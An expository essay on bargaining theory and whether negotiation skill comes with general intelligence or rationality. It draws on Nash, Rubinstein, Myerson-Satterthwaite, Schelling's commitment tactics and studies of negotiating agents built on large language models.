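# General Intelligence and Bargaining Skill in Agents

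## Bargaining, intelligence and three meanings of independence

In bargaining, two or more parties who would all gain from some agreement try to settle which one to make. Buyers and sellers bargain over prices, unions and employers over wages, and governments over borders. Software has begun to bargain too. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022 Walmart used an automated platform to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could never have handled one by one. Some bargainers get more than others, and some fail to reach any agreement when one would have suited everyone. Does bargaining well come with general intelligence or with rationality, or is it a separate skill that an otherwise very able agent could lack?

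Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have treated bargaining skill differently. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), economists long thought that the parties' preferences alone could not determine the deal, and explained the rest by a vague notion of "bargaining ability". In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash instead derived the deal from what each of two people wanted. He assumed that both were highly rational and, separately, "equal in bargaining skill", so skill could make no difference to the result. Binmore and his co-authors followed Nash and left the question of how to bargain better to psychology. Psychologists were slow to study whether intelligence helps. Smithey Fulmer and Barry, in *The Smart Negotiator* (2004), found it puzzling that few scholars had asked what makes a negotiator "smart",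 given how well mental tests predict performance in related activities.

Whether bargaining skill comes with intelligence matters in practice to people who worry about powerful AI systems. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a research programme on how such systems might fall into destructive conflict or waste value in other ways. If bargaining skill does come with intelligence, much of that problem should shrink as the systems improve. Macé and co-authors (2024) doubt that the two arrive together. They wrote that bargaining competence "isn't necessarily a direct corollary of intelligence-relevant capabilities", partly because a system might gain power without ever needing to bargain well.

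Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, quote a standard definition of intelligence as a very general ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience. A negotiator has to do all of those things, but also has to deal with someone else who may be just as clever and want the opposite. Much of the dispute over whether bargaining depends on intelligence is about what "bargaining competence" covers and how strong a link each side has in mind.

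### One bargain, four outcomes

Suppose two firms, A and B, are closing a joint business and must settle two issues. Issue 1 is the right to sell in the north, which is worth 80 points to A and 20 to B. Issue 2 is the right to sell in the south, which is worth 20 points to A and 80 to B. Each point is a thousand pounds of profit. The firms can divide either territory in any proportion, but they cannot pay each other in cash, and neither may sell anywhere until they agree.

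| Outcome | Points to A | Points to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split both issues in half | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Trade: A takes issue 1, B takes issue 2 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| A takes issue 1 and half of issue 2 | 90 | 40 | 130 |

Economists call this a bargaining problem because both firms prefer several agreements to no agreement but rank those agreements differently. Of the outcomes in the table, A likes the last one best and B likes the trade best. A party's outside option is what it gets if it walks away, which is 0 for each firm here. The surplus is the total gain from agreeing, so it is 100 points if the firms split both issues and 160 if they trade.

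An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could help one party without hurting another. Splitting both issues is not efficient, because the trade would give each firm 30 points more. The trade is efficient, and so is the deal that gives A 90 points and B 40, even though its total is 30 points lower than the trade's. In that deal A already has the whole of issue 1, and B can gain only if A gives up some of issue 2, which would lower A's score. Without cash, then, an efficient deal need not be the one with the largest total. With cash, B could pay A the equivalent of 25 points for A's half of issue 2, which would leave A with 105 and B with 55, both better off than at 90 and 40.

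A negotiator can do well or badly at three things. Value creation means finding agreements that enlarge the surplus, as the firms do when they stop halving everything and trade. Value claiming means getting a larger share of a given surplus. Avoiding breakdown means not ending in conflict or without a deal when some deal would have been better for everyone. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) separated the "efficiency" side of bargaining, the search for adjustments that profit both parties, from the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other.

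Negotiation teachers call the trade in the example logrolling. *What is Logrolling?*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, illustrates it with a community group and a company that disagree over cutting down trees on two parcels of land. The group cares most about the parcel with more species. Each side has to know the other's priorities as well as its own to notice that a trade is possible.

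*PieArena (2026)*, a test of AI negotiators, measures value creation and claiming using each party's surplus, which is what the deal is worth to it minus its outside option. The sum of the surpluses, called the "total pie", measures value creation, and each party's fraction of it, called its "pie share", measures value claiming. Suppose B could earn 45 points elsewhere. The trade still gives B 80, but B's surplus is now 35 out of a pie of 115, a share of about 30%. The deal that gives B 40 is no longer possible, because B would do better to leave.

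The same deal often mixes creating value with claiming it. In Nash's own example, two men, Bill and Jack, have nine small objects between them and no money. Nash's solution has Bill give up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. The book, pen, toy and knife all go to the man who values them more. The whip and the bat are worth the same to both men, and Bill gives away the ball even though he values it more than Jack does. Jack's entire gain comes from those three objects, and without them he would have no reason to agree.

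Still, a negotiator can be good at one part of this and bad at another. Someone who always proposes to split everything in half will rarely fail to reach a deal, but each deal will fall 60 points short of the best possible total. Or suppose A is open about its priorities, so both firms see that A should have most of the north and B the south. B then uses this information to demand all of the south and half of the north. If A gives in, A gets 40 points and B gets 90. The total rises from 100 under an even split to 130, but A gets less than it would have from the even split.

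The opposite type always holds out for 90. This can work, because 90 points out of 130 (69%) is more than half of 160. Michael Wheeler of Harvard Business School notes in *Expanding the Pie*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, that 70% of a small pie may be worth more than 50% of a slightly larger one. But holding out risks breakdown. If A could have had the trade for certain, demanding 90 is worth it only when the chance that B walks out is below one in nine, or about 11%. A negotiator who provokes more walkouts than that will do worse on average than one who accepts the trade, even if the completed deals look impressive.

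AI negotiators show the same unevenness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, tested agents built on large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text). The leading agents nearly always closed a deal but differed in how much of the surplus they got. The agents in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) also agreed readily, but routinely missed trades that would have improved the deal. So intelligence might bring one of these abilities without another. Macé and co-authors were mainly concerned with breakdown, particularly between agents whose demands are incompatible, so pointing to an AI system that drives a hard bargain does not address their concern.

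### Intelligence, capability and rationality

In people, general intelligence is the ability that shows up across many unrelated mental tasks. The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on all the others. Deary and colleagues describe how John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found a general component in every one, which accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. That corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.6 between a typical test and the common factor, whose cause is unknown. The remaining differences come from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills that matter for only one test, luck and measurement error.

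If negotiating is like other mental tasks, more intelligent people should be somewhat better at it, though there could still be a large separate skill specific to negotiating. It is less clear how similar negotiating is to those tasks because, unlike a vocabulary test, it involves an opponent.

The counterpart for AI models is general capability, which researchers estimate from scores on broad benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The common factor looks even stronger here. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks and found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with the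 40–60% that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence in people.

These figures don't show that all of an AI model's abilities rise and fall together. Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so two abilities can rise together from one generation of models to the next without either depending on the other. Zhu also found that several factors predicted scores on a left-out benchmark somewhat better than a single index did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, although some of the correlations in that analysis rest on as few as five models. A strong general factor makes it more likely that capable models bargain well, but researchers still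 need to measure whether they do.

Bargaining theorists call an agent rational if it chooses the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Nash built his theory on a utility scale of this kind, which exists only if the agent's preferences are consistent. For example, someone who prefers a Cadillac to a Buick, and a Buick to a bicycle, must also prefer the Cadillac to the bicycle.

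None of this requires the agent to be clever. Suppose that A makes B a final offer of 40 points, take it or leave it, and that B cares about nothing except its own points. A program of ten lines that accepts anything above zero acts rationally in B's place, though it could not answer a single question on an intelligence test. A brilliant lawyer who refuses the offer because she is annoyed, and gets nothing, acts irrationally. (If she would honestly give up 40 points to avoid being pushed around, her refusal is rational after all. The definition covers how an agent pursues its aims and puts no limit on what the aims are.)

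A rational agent can also have false beliefs. If A is 95% sure that B will accept 40 points, demanding 90 has an expected value of 85.5, which is more than the 80 A could have had from the trade. It is therefore rational for A to demand 90, even if it has misjudged B and gets nothing.

Proofs about rational agents therefore apply to intelligent agents only to the extent that intelligence makes them rational, and it may not make them completely rational. Clifton warns that advanced AI systems will not necessarily behave like rational agents. Some may follow a messy set of rules of thumb that no utility function describes well.

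### Skill, power and disposition

Some people do well in negotiations because they started in a strong position. This advantage is called bargaining power, and it is easy to mistake for skill. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of Aruna, who will sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan, who will pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they will probably agree on £60,000. If Mohan is desperate for a house and Aruna is in no hurry, the price may rise to £69,000, even though Aruna is no better at negotiating. An outside option can also help her. If another buyer has made her a firm offer of £65,000, she will get at least that much however badly she haggles.

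Power and skill overlap somewhat, because a good negotiator will often find another buyer before the talks begin. Muthoo notes that a union can strengthen its bargaining position by building up a strike fund the year before. For most purposes it is enough to count what the parties have when talks begin as power, and what they do during the talks as skill.

Disposition is what an agent is trying to achieve, such as cooperating, winning or being liked. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which every agent used the same language model and only the entrants' instructions differed. Agents with warm instructions closed more deals, while agents with dominant ones claimed more in the deals they closed. General capability cannot explain this difference, because the model was the same. The difference is not necessarily one of skill either, since an agent that lets B have the larger share because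 it cares about B has not failed.

One way to find out is to tell the same agreeable negotiator that only its own points count. If it then gets 90 in the two-issue example, it could have done so all along and was being generous. If it still gets 50, it doesn't know how to do better.

Schelling objected to the terms "bargaining power" and "bargaining skill". He pointed out that if they only mean that negotiations "are won by those who win", then the advantage goes to the skilled by definition. The claim is worth arguing about only if an observer can identify skill without simply inferring it from the result. One workable definition of bargaining skill is whatever an agent adds to its own results when its position and aims stay the same. An experiment can measure this by putting many negotiators in the same role, with the same instructions, against the same range of opponents. If B has an outside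 option of 45 points, nearly everyone who plays B will do better than they would without it, so skill has to be measured by comparing B players with one another.

### What "independent" can mean

Someone who says that bargaining skill is independent of intelligence could be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

Statistical independence is the claim that, across agents, bargaining results do not rise with general ability. Researchers can test it by checking whether ability scores and bargaining results correlate across many agents. A small study that finds no correlation proves little, since any single result depends heavily on the opponent and on luck. A correlation among AI models would not establish the cause either, for the reason that Zhu's release dates suggest. The answer may also depend on which part of bargaining a researcher measures. In the simulated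 supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate (2026)*, the weakest class of models captured 91.0% of the available surplus and the strongest class 98.9%, while the division of that surplus depended on which company made the model and how patient the parties were.

Separability is the claim that training or design can raise or lower bargaining skill while general ability stays the same. An intervention can settle this, such as training a model to negotiate and measuring its bargaining skill and benchmark scores before and after. A correlation between the two cannot, however high it is. There is at least a reason to expect such training to improve bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information (2026)* attributes the failures of general-purpose models to a mismatch between what their original training rewards (fluency and agreeableness) and what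 a negotiator needs, such as keeping to numerical limits and planning over several rounds.

Insufficiency is the claim that no amount of intelligence or rationality guarantees that agents reach an efficient deal. Experiments on existing agents don't help much to establish it, because a critic can attribute any failure to agree to a lack of intelligence or rationality. But a single sound model in which perfectly rational agents waste some of the surplus is enough to show that rationality is no guarantee. In a model by Binmore and colleagues, two rational players know everything about each other and pay the same small cost for every round of talks, yet in some equilibria (combinations of strategies that neither player has a reason to abandon) they turn down offers before they agree. Extending the point to intelligence requires a further argument that greater intelligence would not prevent this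 waste. Refuting insufficiency would require showing that agents above some level of ability always reach an efficient deal, whoever they are dealing with.

Statistical independence and separability can each be true without the other, so neither is a stronger version of the other. Suppose the bargaining results of a hundred AI models rise steadily with their general capability. A developer trains one of the weakest models only on negotiations, and it then bargains as well as the best of them but scores no higher on anything else. Separability is true in this case, but statistical independence is false. Now suppose people's bargaining results depended on an inborn temperament that was unrelated to their test scores and that no course could change. Statistical independence would then be true, but separability would be false.

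Insufficiency can hold or fail in the same way. If 30% of bargains broke down among the least able agents and 5% among the most able, but the rate never fell below 5%, insufficiency would hold even though ability greatly reduced breakdowns. If every pair of agents above some ability threshold reached an efficient deal, insufficiency would be false, but training might still improve the bargaining of agents below the threshold without changing anything else about them.

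Macé and co-authors make a modest claim: capability does not "necessarily" entail competence at bargaining. The two could still be strongly correlated, so evidence that better AI models are better negotiators does not refute the claim. But the claim also gives no reason to expect that highly capable systems will bargain badly. Anyone who wants to base safety work on it also needs an estimate of how often capable systems would fail if nobody intervened. They also need separability, because the work has nothing to target if nobody can improve bargaining without making the system more capable in general.

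## What rational play settles about the division, and what it leaves open

When Nash assumed equal bargaining skill in 1950, he allowed that two highly rational people could differ in it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he argued instead that the question of who bargains better should not come up between people who are intelligent and rational enough.

Nash assumed that each party knows exactly what the other wants. Much haggling consists of attempts to mislead the other party about this, which cannot work under Nash's assumption. For example, a buyer gains nothing by pleading poverty if the seller knows the buyer would pay up to £70,000.

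Some other factor must still determine who gets what. Binmore and colleagues report that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, expected this to be psychological traits outside their model.

### Nash's solution and its rivals

Nash settled the division by setting conditions that a sensible rule for choosing a deal would have to meet. The rule should never choose a deal if another would suit both parties better. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both should gain equally. Nash wrote that this condition expresses equality of bargaining skill. Multiplying one party's utility numbers by a constant should not change the deal, because utility has no natural unit. Finally, if the parties would choose a certain deal from a list, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are unavailable.

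The only rule that meets all of these conditions chooses the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. Suppose A and B can divide 100 units, and their outside options are 0 for A and 20 for B. If A takes x units, B gains 80 − x over its outside option, so the product is x(80 − x). This is 1,500 if A takes 30 or 50 units, and it peaks at 1,600 if A takes 40. A therefore gets 40 and B gets 60, which is each party's outside option plus half of the surplus of 80.

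We can rescale both parties' utilities so that the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each. No possible deal then has a total above 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the first deal would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. In that set, efficiency and symmetry rule out every deal except the one worth 1 to each party. By the last condition, that deal remains the solution when the extra deals are removed.

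Because Nash's solution uses utility, a party's attitude to risk affects what it gets. Suppose A and B are dividing £100 and neither has an outside option. A's utility is proportional to the money it receives, while B's is the square root of the money it receives, so B would be as happy with a certain £25 as with an even chance of £100 or nothing. Nash's solution gives A about £67 and B about £33. B gets less because it dislikes risk, and it would get the same share even if it were the better reasoner.

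Real parties often divide the surplus unevenly, so economists also use a weighted version of the rule, which raises A's gain to the power w and B's gain to the power 1 − w before multiplying them. In the 100-unit example, A gets a fraction w of the surplus. If w is 0.7, A gets 56 units and B gets 44.

Economists usually call the weight "bargaining power", and some count haggling skill as part of it. But the weight explains nothing by itself, because some weight will fit any division of the surplus. If A leaves with 56 units, we can calculate that w must have been 0.7. Saying that A did well because it had a high weight is the circular reasoning that Schelling complained about.

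The weight is more informative if it comes from something other than the result. Binmore and colleagues derive it from each party's impatience and the risk that the talks collapse. In their model, a party's weight is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ), where ρ is the rate at which delayed gains lose value for that party and λ is the rate at which outside events break off the talks. Suppose A discounts the future at 5% a year and B at 10%, and a collapse would leave both with nothing. If there is no risk of collapse, the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 and A gets two thirds of the surplus. If λ is 100% a year, A gets only 51%, because the risk of collapse is the same for both parties and is much larger than the difference in their discount rates.

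Not everyone accepts Nash's condition about crossing deals off the list. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions also leads to a unique solution. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose neither party has an outside option and A has no use for more than 50 of the 100 units. Nash's solution still gives each party 50, because the limit only removes deals that the parties would not have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives B twice as much as A, about 67 units to 33, because B could have gained up to 100 and A only 50.

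The case for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is easier to see when the possible deals improve. In the earlier example of two firms dividing sales territories, both solutions pick the trade that gives each firm 80 points. Now suppose a new distribution system lets A earn 100 points while B earns 76. The firms can also choose any mixture of this deal and the one that gives B 100 points and A nothing. For any amount A earns, B can now earn at least as much as before. Yet Nash's solution picks the new deal, so the improvement leaves B 4 points worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each firm about 81 points.

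A defender of Nash can reply that the most a party could have gained is a poor guide to what it should get, since the other party would never have agreed to it. Both sets of conditions are reasonable, and rationality alone does not determine which set to adopt. Clifton points out that a proposed settlement can fail if the two agents use different solutions.

### Offers and counter-offers

Nash's conditions describe the deal but not how the parties reach it. Ariel Rubinstein modeled that process in 1982, in a model that Binmore and colleagues set out in detail. A proposes a way to divide the surplus. B either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one round later. They keep taking turns, with no limit on the number of rounds.

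Delay hurts both parties because each values a gain less if it comes later. A party's discount factor is the fraction of a gain's value that remains after one round of waiting. A's discount factor is δ₁ and B's is δ₂. Rubinstein looked for strategies that remain each party's best choice at every point in the talks. This rules out empty threats, which a party would have no reason to carry out.

Let x be the share A gets when A makes the offer, and y the share B gets when B makes the offer. If B refuses A's offer, it can have y one round later, which is worth δ₂y to B now. A therefore offers B exactly δ₂y and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δ₂y. The same reasoning from B's side gives y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting the two together gives A's share when it proposes first:

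x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

| A's discount factor | B's discount factor | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 50% |

When B's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8, B loses more than a third of its share only because it is less patient and both parties know it.

Rubinstein proved that this is the only possible outcome under his assumptions, and that the parties agree in the first round. Avner Shaked and John Sutton later gave a proof that shows why. A never has to offer B more than the discounted value of the most B could get in any equilibrium that starts with B's offer, which sets a minimum for A's share. A's minimum then sets a maximum for B's share, and these limits meet at the division in the formula.

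With equal discount factors of 0.9, A gets slightly more than half because it makes the first offer. This advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter and a one-round delay reduces the value of a deal by less. In a version of the model where the parties don't mind waiting but each refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks for good, the division approaches Nash's solution as that risk approaches zero. This is a good reason to take his solution seriously, since Rubinstein's parties pursue only their own interests and aren't trying to satisfy any conditions on the result.

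Outside options work differently in the two models. Nash's solution gave B 60 units out of 100 because B could get 20 elsewhere. But suppose B has to leave the talks to collect those 20 units, the two parties are equally patient and the rounds are short. B will get about 50 by staying, so A has no reason to believe B would leave for 20 and can ignore the option. If B could get 60 elsewhere, A would have to give B 60. B's 20 units raise its share as in Nash's solution only if B receives them when an outside event ends the talks. According to Binmore and colleagues, economists who study wage negotiations commonly overlook this and put the outside option straight into Nash's formula.

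Patience and outside options therefore determine the division in Rubinstein's model. Differences in reasoning ability play no part because the model assumes that both parties reason perfectly. It doesn't cover bargaining between a strong reasoner and a weak one, so it is not evidence that intelligence and bargaining results are unrelated in practice.

Rubinstein's single answer also depends on the details of the model. If each party pays a fixed cost per round instead of discounting, and A makes the first offer, A takes the whole surplus when its cost is even slightly lower than B's. When A's cost is slightly higher, A gets only an amount equal to B's cost for one round. If the parties discount as before but can divide a dollar only into whole cents, any division can be an equilibrium when their common discount factor is above 0.99. The same is true when three parties must all agree and their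 common discount factor is at least one half.

*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* reaches a similar result by letting the parties choose how to treat each other while they disagree, as a union does when it decides whether to strike during wage talks. Some of these games still have a single outcome with immediate agreement. Others have many equilibria if the parties are patient enough, including some in which fully rational and fully informed parties delay agreement. Rationality then permits several divisions, and something else has to select one, which could be custom, what each party expects of the other, or skill.

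### When each side knows only its own value

In most real negotiations, the parties have private information, meaning facts about their own values, options or strength that the other party does not know. A seller knows the lowest price she would accept but has to guess the most the buyer would pay.

A rational seller and buyer may each know what a good is worth to themselves without being sure that the buyer values it more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can then guarantee a trade whenever the buyer does value it more, if both are free to refuse and nobody subsidises them. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains the theorem and its conditions.

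Each party gains by misstating its value. One way to remove this incentive is to have the buyer pay the value the seller states and the seller receive the value the buyer states. Neither can then improve the price it faces by lying. But if the seller values the good at £30 and the buyer at £70, the buyer pays £30, the seller receives £70 and an outsider has to supply the remaining £40. If each value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, the outsider pays about £17 per meeting on average. The parties could not cover this cost through an entry fee, because a seller who values the good at £100 expects to gain nothing and would stay away.

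Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simpler procedure without a subsidy. The buyer and seller submit sealed offers at the same time. They trade only if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, at the price halfway between the two. If values are spread evenly between £0 and £100, then in the best equilibrium, according to Ausubel and colleagues, the seller asks for two thirds of her value plus £25, and the buyer bids two thirds of his value plus £8.33.

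If the seller values the good at £30 and the buyer at £70, she asks for £45, he bids £55 and they trade at £50. If their values are £40 and £60, she asks for £51.67, he bids £48.33 and they don't trade, so they forgo a gain of £20. In general, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £25, so 44% of the pairs who could gain from trading fail to trade. Their gains would have been small, so the procedure still realises about 84% of the possible surplus, and no other procedure does better on average in this case.

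The theorem directly supports the claim that rationality does not guarantee an efficient deal. The inefficiency comes from the parties' incentives, so better reasoning alone would not remove it. A way for each party to prove to the other what the deal is worth to it might remove it.

The theorem depends on its conditions. If both parties know that the seller's value is below £40 and the buyer's is above £60, they can trade at £50. Efficient trade may also be possible if the two values are correlated. In a market with many buyers and sellers, the inefficiency shrinks quickly, falling to roughly a quarter when the number on each side doubles.

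Private information can also prevent far more worthwhile trades than it does in the sealed-offer example. In a case based on the work of the economist George Akerlof, only the seller knows how good a used car is. Suppose the car is worth anything from £0 to £10,000 to her, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Both know that a trade would always be worthwhile. But if the buyer offers £6,000, only sellers who value their cars below £6,000 will accept. Those cars are worth £3,000 to their owners on average and £4,500 to him, so he expects to lose £1,500. He would expect a loss at every other price too, and Ausubel and colleagues show that no other voluntary procedure would produce any trade either.

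### Where skill comes back

These models leave no room for skill because they assume common knowledge, unlimited computation and a fixed procedure. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Even in the sealed-offer game, where values are private, both parties know the range of possible values and each other's bidding rule.

When some of that common knowledge is missing, a bargainer can gain by reading people well. Suppose a seller who values the good at £40 can tell what the buyer is about to bid, and he doesn't suspect it. If the buyer values the good at £60, he will bid £48.33. Her usual offer of £51.67 would lose the sale, but she can ask for £48 and save it, which creates value because the good is worth more to him than to her. If he values it at £90, he will bid £68.33, and her usual offer would lead to a price of £60. She can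 ask for £68 instead and get about £8 more, but this gain comes entirely from the buyer, since the sale would have happened anyway.

A negotiator must also judge whether the other party will behave as the theory predicts. Clifton notes that people typically refuse unfair splits in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. Someone who offers such a person 29% because Rubinstein's formula recommends it may end up with nothing. To avoid this, the proposer needs to know something about people, which the definition of rationality does not guarantee.

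Assuming unlimited computation also hides the difficulty of finding possible deals. Nash's parties start with a complete list of deals and know what each is worth to both of them. In his barter example, nine objects can be divided between two people in only 512 ways, so a patient person could check them all. With 30 objects, there are more than a billion ways. Real negotiators also have to think of options that nobody has listed. Binmore and colleagues left another question to psychology, namely how bargainers work out what is jointly feasible, yet this is a large part of value creation. General intelligence seems most likely to help with this task, because searching through many options is useful in other kinds of problem-solving too.

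The fixed procedure matters because small changes in the rules can change who gets what. In Rubinstein's model, a party with an outside option can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. Shaked considered quick deals over the telephone, where a party can make an offer, call it final and hang up if the other refuses. The other party believes this threat in some equilibria of the game but not in others. If only one party may make offers, that party has all the bargaining power. In real negotiations, the parties can argue about who speaks first, when the deadline falls and whether an offer is final, or try to settle these points by committing themselves in advance, so a negotiator can gain a great deal before they discuss price.

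## Commitment, and when understanding more gets a worse deal

A bargainer commits by giving up options in advance, in a way the other party can believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that having more options can hurt a bargainer, even though nobody has to use them. The other party can see those options too, and will push for the worst deal the bargainer would still accept.

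Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. He wants to pay $16,000, but she won't believe him if he says that this is his limit. So he makes it his limit by betting a third person $5,000 that he won't pay more. At any price above $16,000, he would now gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, she has to take it.

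She can still get out of this by paying the third person to cancel the bet. He should be willing to do so for a small fee, since he collects nothing if she sells at $16,000. The buyer's tactic therefore works best if the third person is hard to reach. Union leaders can use a similar tactic by convincing their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less than $2 an hour. The leaders then can't accept $1.60 without risking their own positions, and the employer knows this.

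An agent can sometimes bargain better by being less reasonable or less able to understand. Schelling thought that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's doorstep unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threat of mutual harm is also useless against someone who can't understand it. Schelling concluded that being "inalienably and manifestly rational" is not always an advantage. The disadvantage arises when both adverbs apply, meaning that the agent can't stop being rational and other people can tell.

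### A machine that can only demand 80

Suppose A and B can divide 100 points but get nothing if they disagree. A can negotiate in person, which will lead to an even split, or send a machine that demands 80 and can do nothing else. B will know this about the machine before replying.

| | A negotiates in person | A sends the machine |
|---|---|---|
| B always chooses its best reply | 50 each | 80 to A, 20 to B |
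| B refuses anything below 50 | 50 each | Nothing for either |

B's best reply to the machine is to take 20, since the alternative is nothing. If A knows that B will reason this way, A sends the machine. If A knows that B refuses anything below 50, sending the machine would get A nothing, so A negotiates in person and B gets 50. When A is unsure, sending the machine gets A more on average only if the chance that B will accept 20 is above 62.5%.

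B would also be safe if it couldn't understand the machine and A knew this. B would keep asking for 50 as if it were talking to a person, so A would gain nothing by sending the machine. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) discusses the opposite extreme, where knowing everything puts a player at a disadvantage in certain games. Steven Brams has called this the "paradox of omniscience".

B loses the 30 points because it makes the best of whatever situation it finds and A knows this, not because of high intelligence alone. The ten-line program that accepts any offer above zero would lose them too, but a highly intelligent agent with a firm policy of refusing low offers would not. Intelligence is a handicap only if it makes an agent more likely to understand a commitment and then give in to it.

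### Why a readiness to refuse can pay

In experiments with the take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum game, responders very often reject offers below a quarter of the money, and an even split is often the most common offer.

Once an offer of £1 out of £10 has arrived, refusing it only costs the responder £1. A policy of refusing low offers helps her earlier, by changing what the proposer offers. If he knows that she will accept anything, he offers £1 and keeps £9. If he knows that she refuses anything under £4, he does best to offer £4, and she never has to refuse. Her policy costs her money only when the proposer doesn't know about it or misjudges it.

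Usually he has to guess. If he offers £4, he keeps £6 for certain. If he offers £1, he keeps £9 from the responders who accept and nothing from the rest. He should therefore offer £4 if more than a third of responders would refuse £1. Responders who would have taken £1 then get £4 as well, because he can't tell them apart from the stubborn ones.

### Imitating the stubborn

Both sides can try to profit from this kind of confusion. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) modeled bargaining in which each party is probably rational but may be a stubborn type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Neither party knows the other's type.

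Suppose the only stubborn type demands 80 of the 100 points, each party has a 1% chance of being that type, and a deal loses value at 1% a day. A rational party also starts by demanding 80, because any other demand would reveal that it is rational. Abreu and Gul proved that if offers can follow one another quickly, a party known to be rational must give in almost at once, as long as the other might still be stubborn. So each rational party has only two real choices: keep demanding 80 or accept 20.

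Waiting one more day costs a party 0.2 points, which is 1% of the 20 it could have now. If the other party gives in, it gains 60, because it gets 80 instead of 20. Waiting is therefore exactly worth the cost if the other party has a 1 in 300 chance of giving in that day. If the chance were higher, it would pay to keep waiting, and if it were lower, it would be better to give in immediately. In equilibrium, each party gives in at random at just this rate. If the stubborn type demands a share α and deals lose value at a rate r, the rate of giving in is:

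r(1 − α)/(2α − 1)

The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be truly stubborn. That probability rises from 1% to 10% after about 690 days, and reaches 100% after about 1,380 days, because every rational party would have given in by then. The average delay is about 150 days. A rational party can expect only 20 points, since giving in on the first day is as good as any other plan. Delay destroys more than 60 of the 100 points, even though there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the parties never agree.

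An agent can gain a lot from a slightly worse reputation for being reasonable. If A has a 5% chance of being stubborn and B still has a 1% chance, B gives in immediately four times out of five. A can then expect 68 points if it is rational, while a rational B can still expect only 20, even though A is no cleverer or more patient than B.

More careful reasoning wouldn't help either party, because the model already assumes that the rational types reason perfectly. A party that proved on its own that it was rational would have to accept 20 straight away, so proof would help only if both parties gave it together. The model is therefore another case in which rationality doesn't guarantee an efficient deal.

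The waste is so large here partly because the only stubborn type is greedy. Abreu and Gul also showed that if stubborn types might make a wide range of demands, the delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero. Two equally patient parties then get about half each. So the model gives little reason to expect long delays between agents that are almost certainly rational, unless the stubborn demands they could imitate are all extreme.

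People do seem to imitate stubbornness. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory experiment, in a paper also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*. Participants copied the stubborn types that the researchers had introduced, broadly as the theory predicts.

### Racing to commit

If the first party to commit gets the larger share, both parties have a reason to commit quickly. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considered agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo called such agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless doing so would harm their reputation too much.

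An agent can move first in such a race without acting earlier. Suppose A will build its machine next year. B predicts this today and settles for 20. B has in effect moved second, although A hasn't done anything yet. B might have done better by committing before it thought about A's plans.

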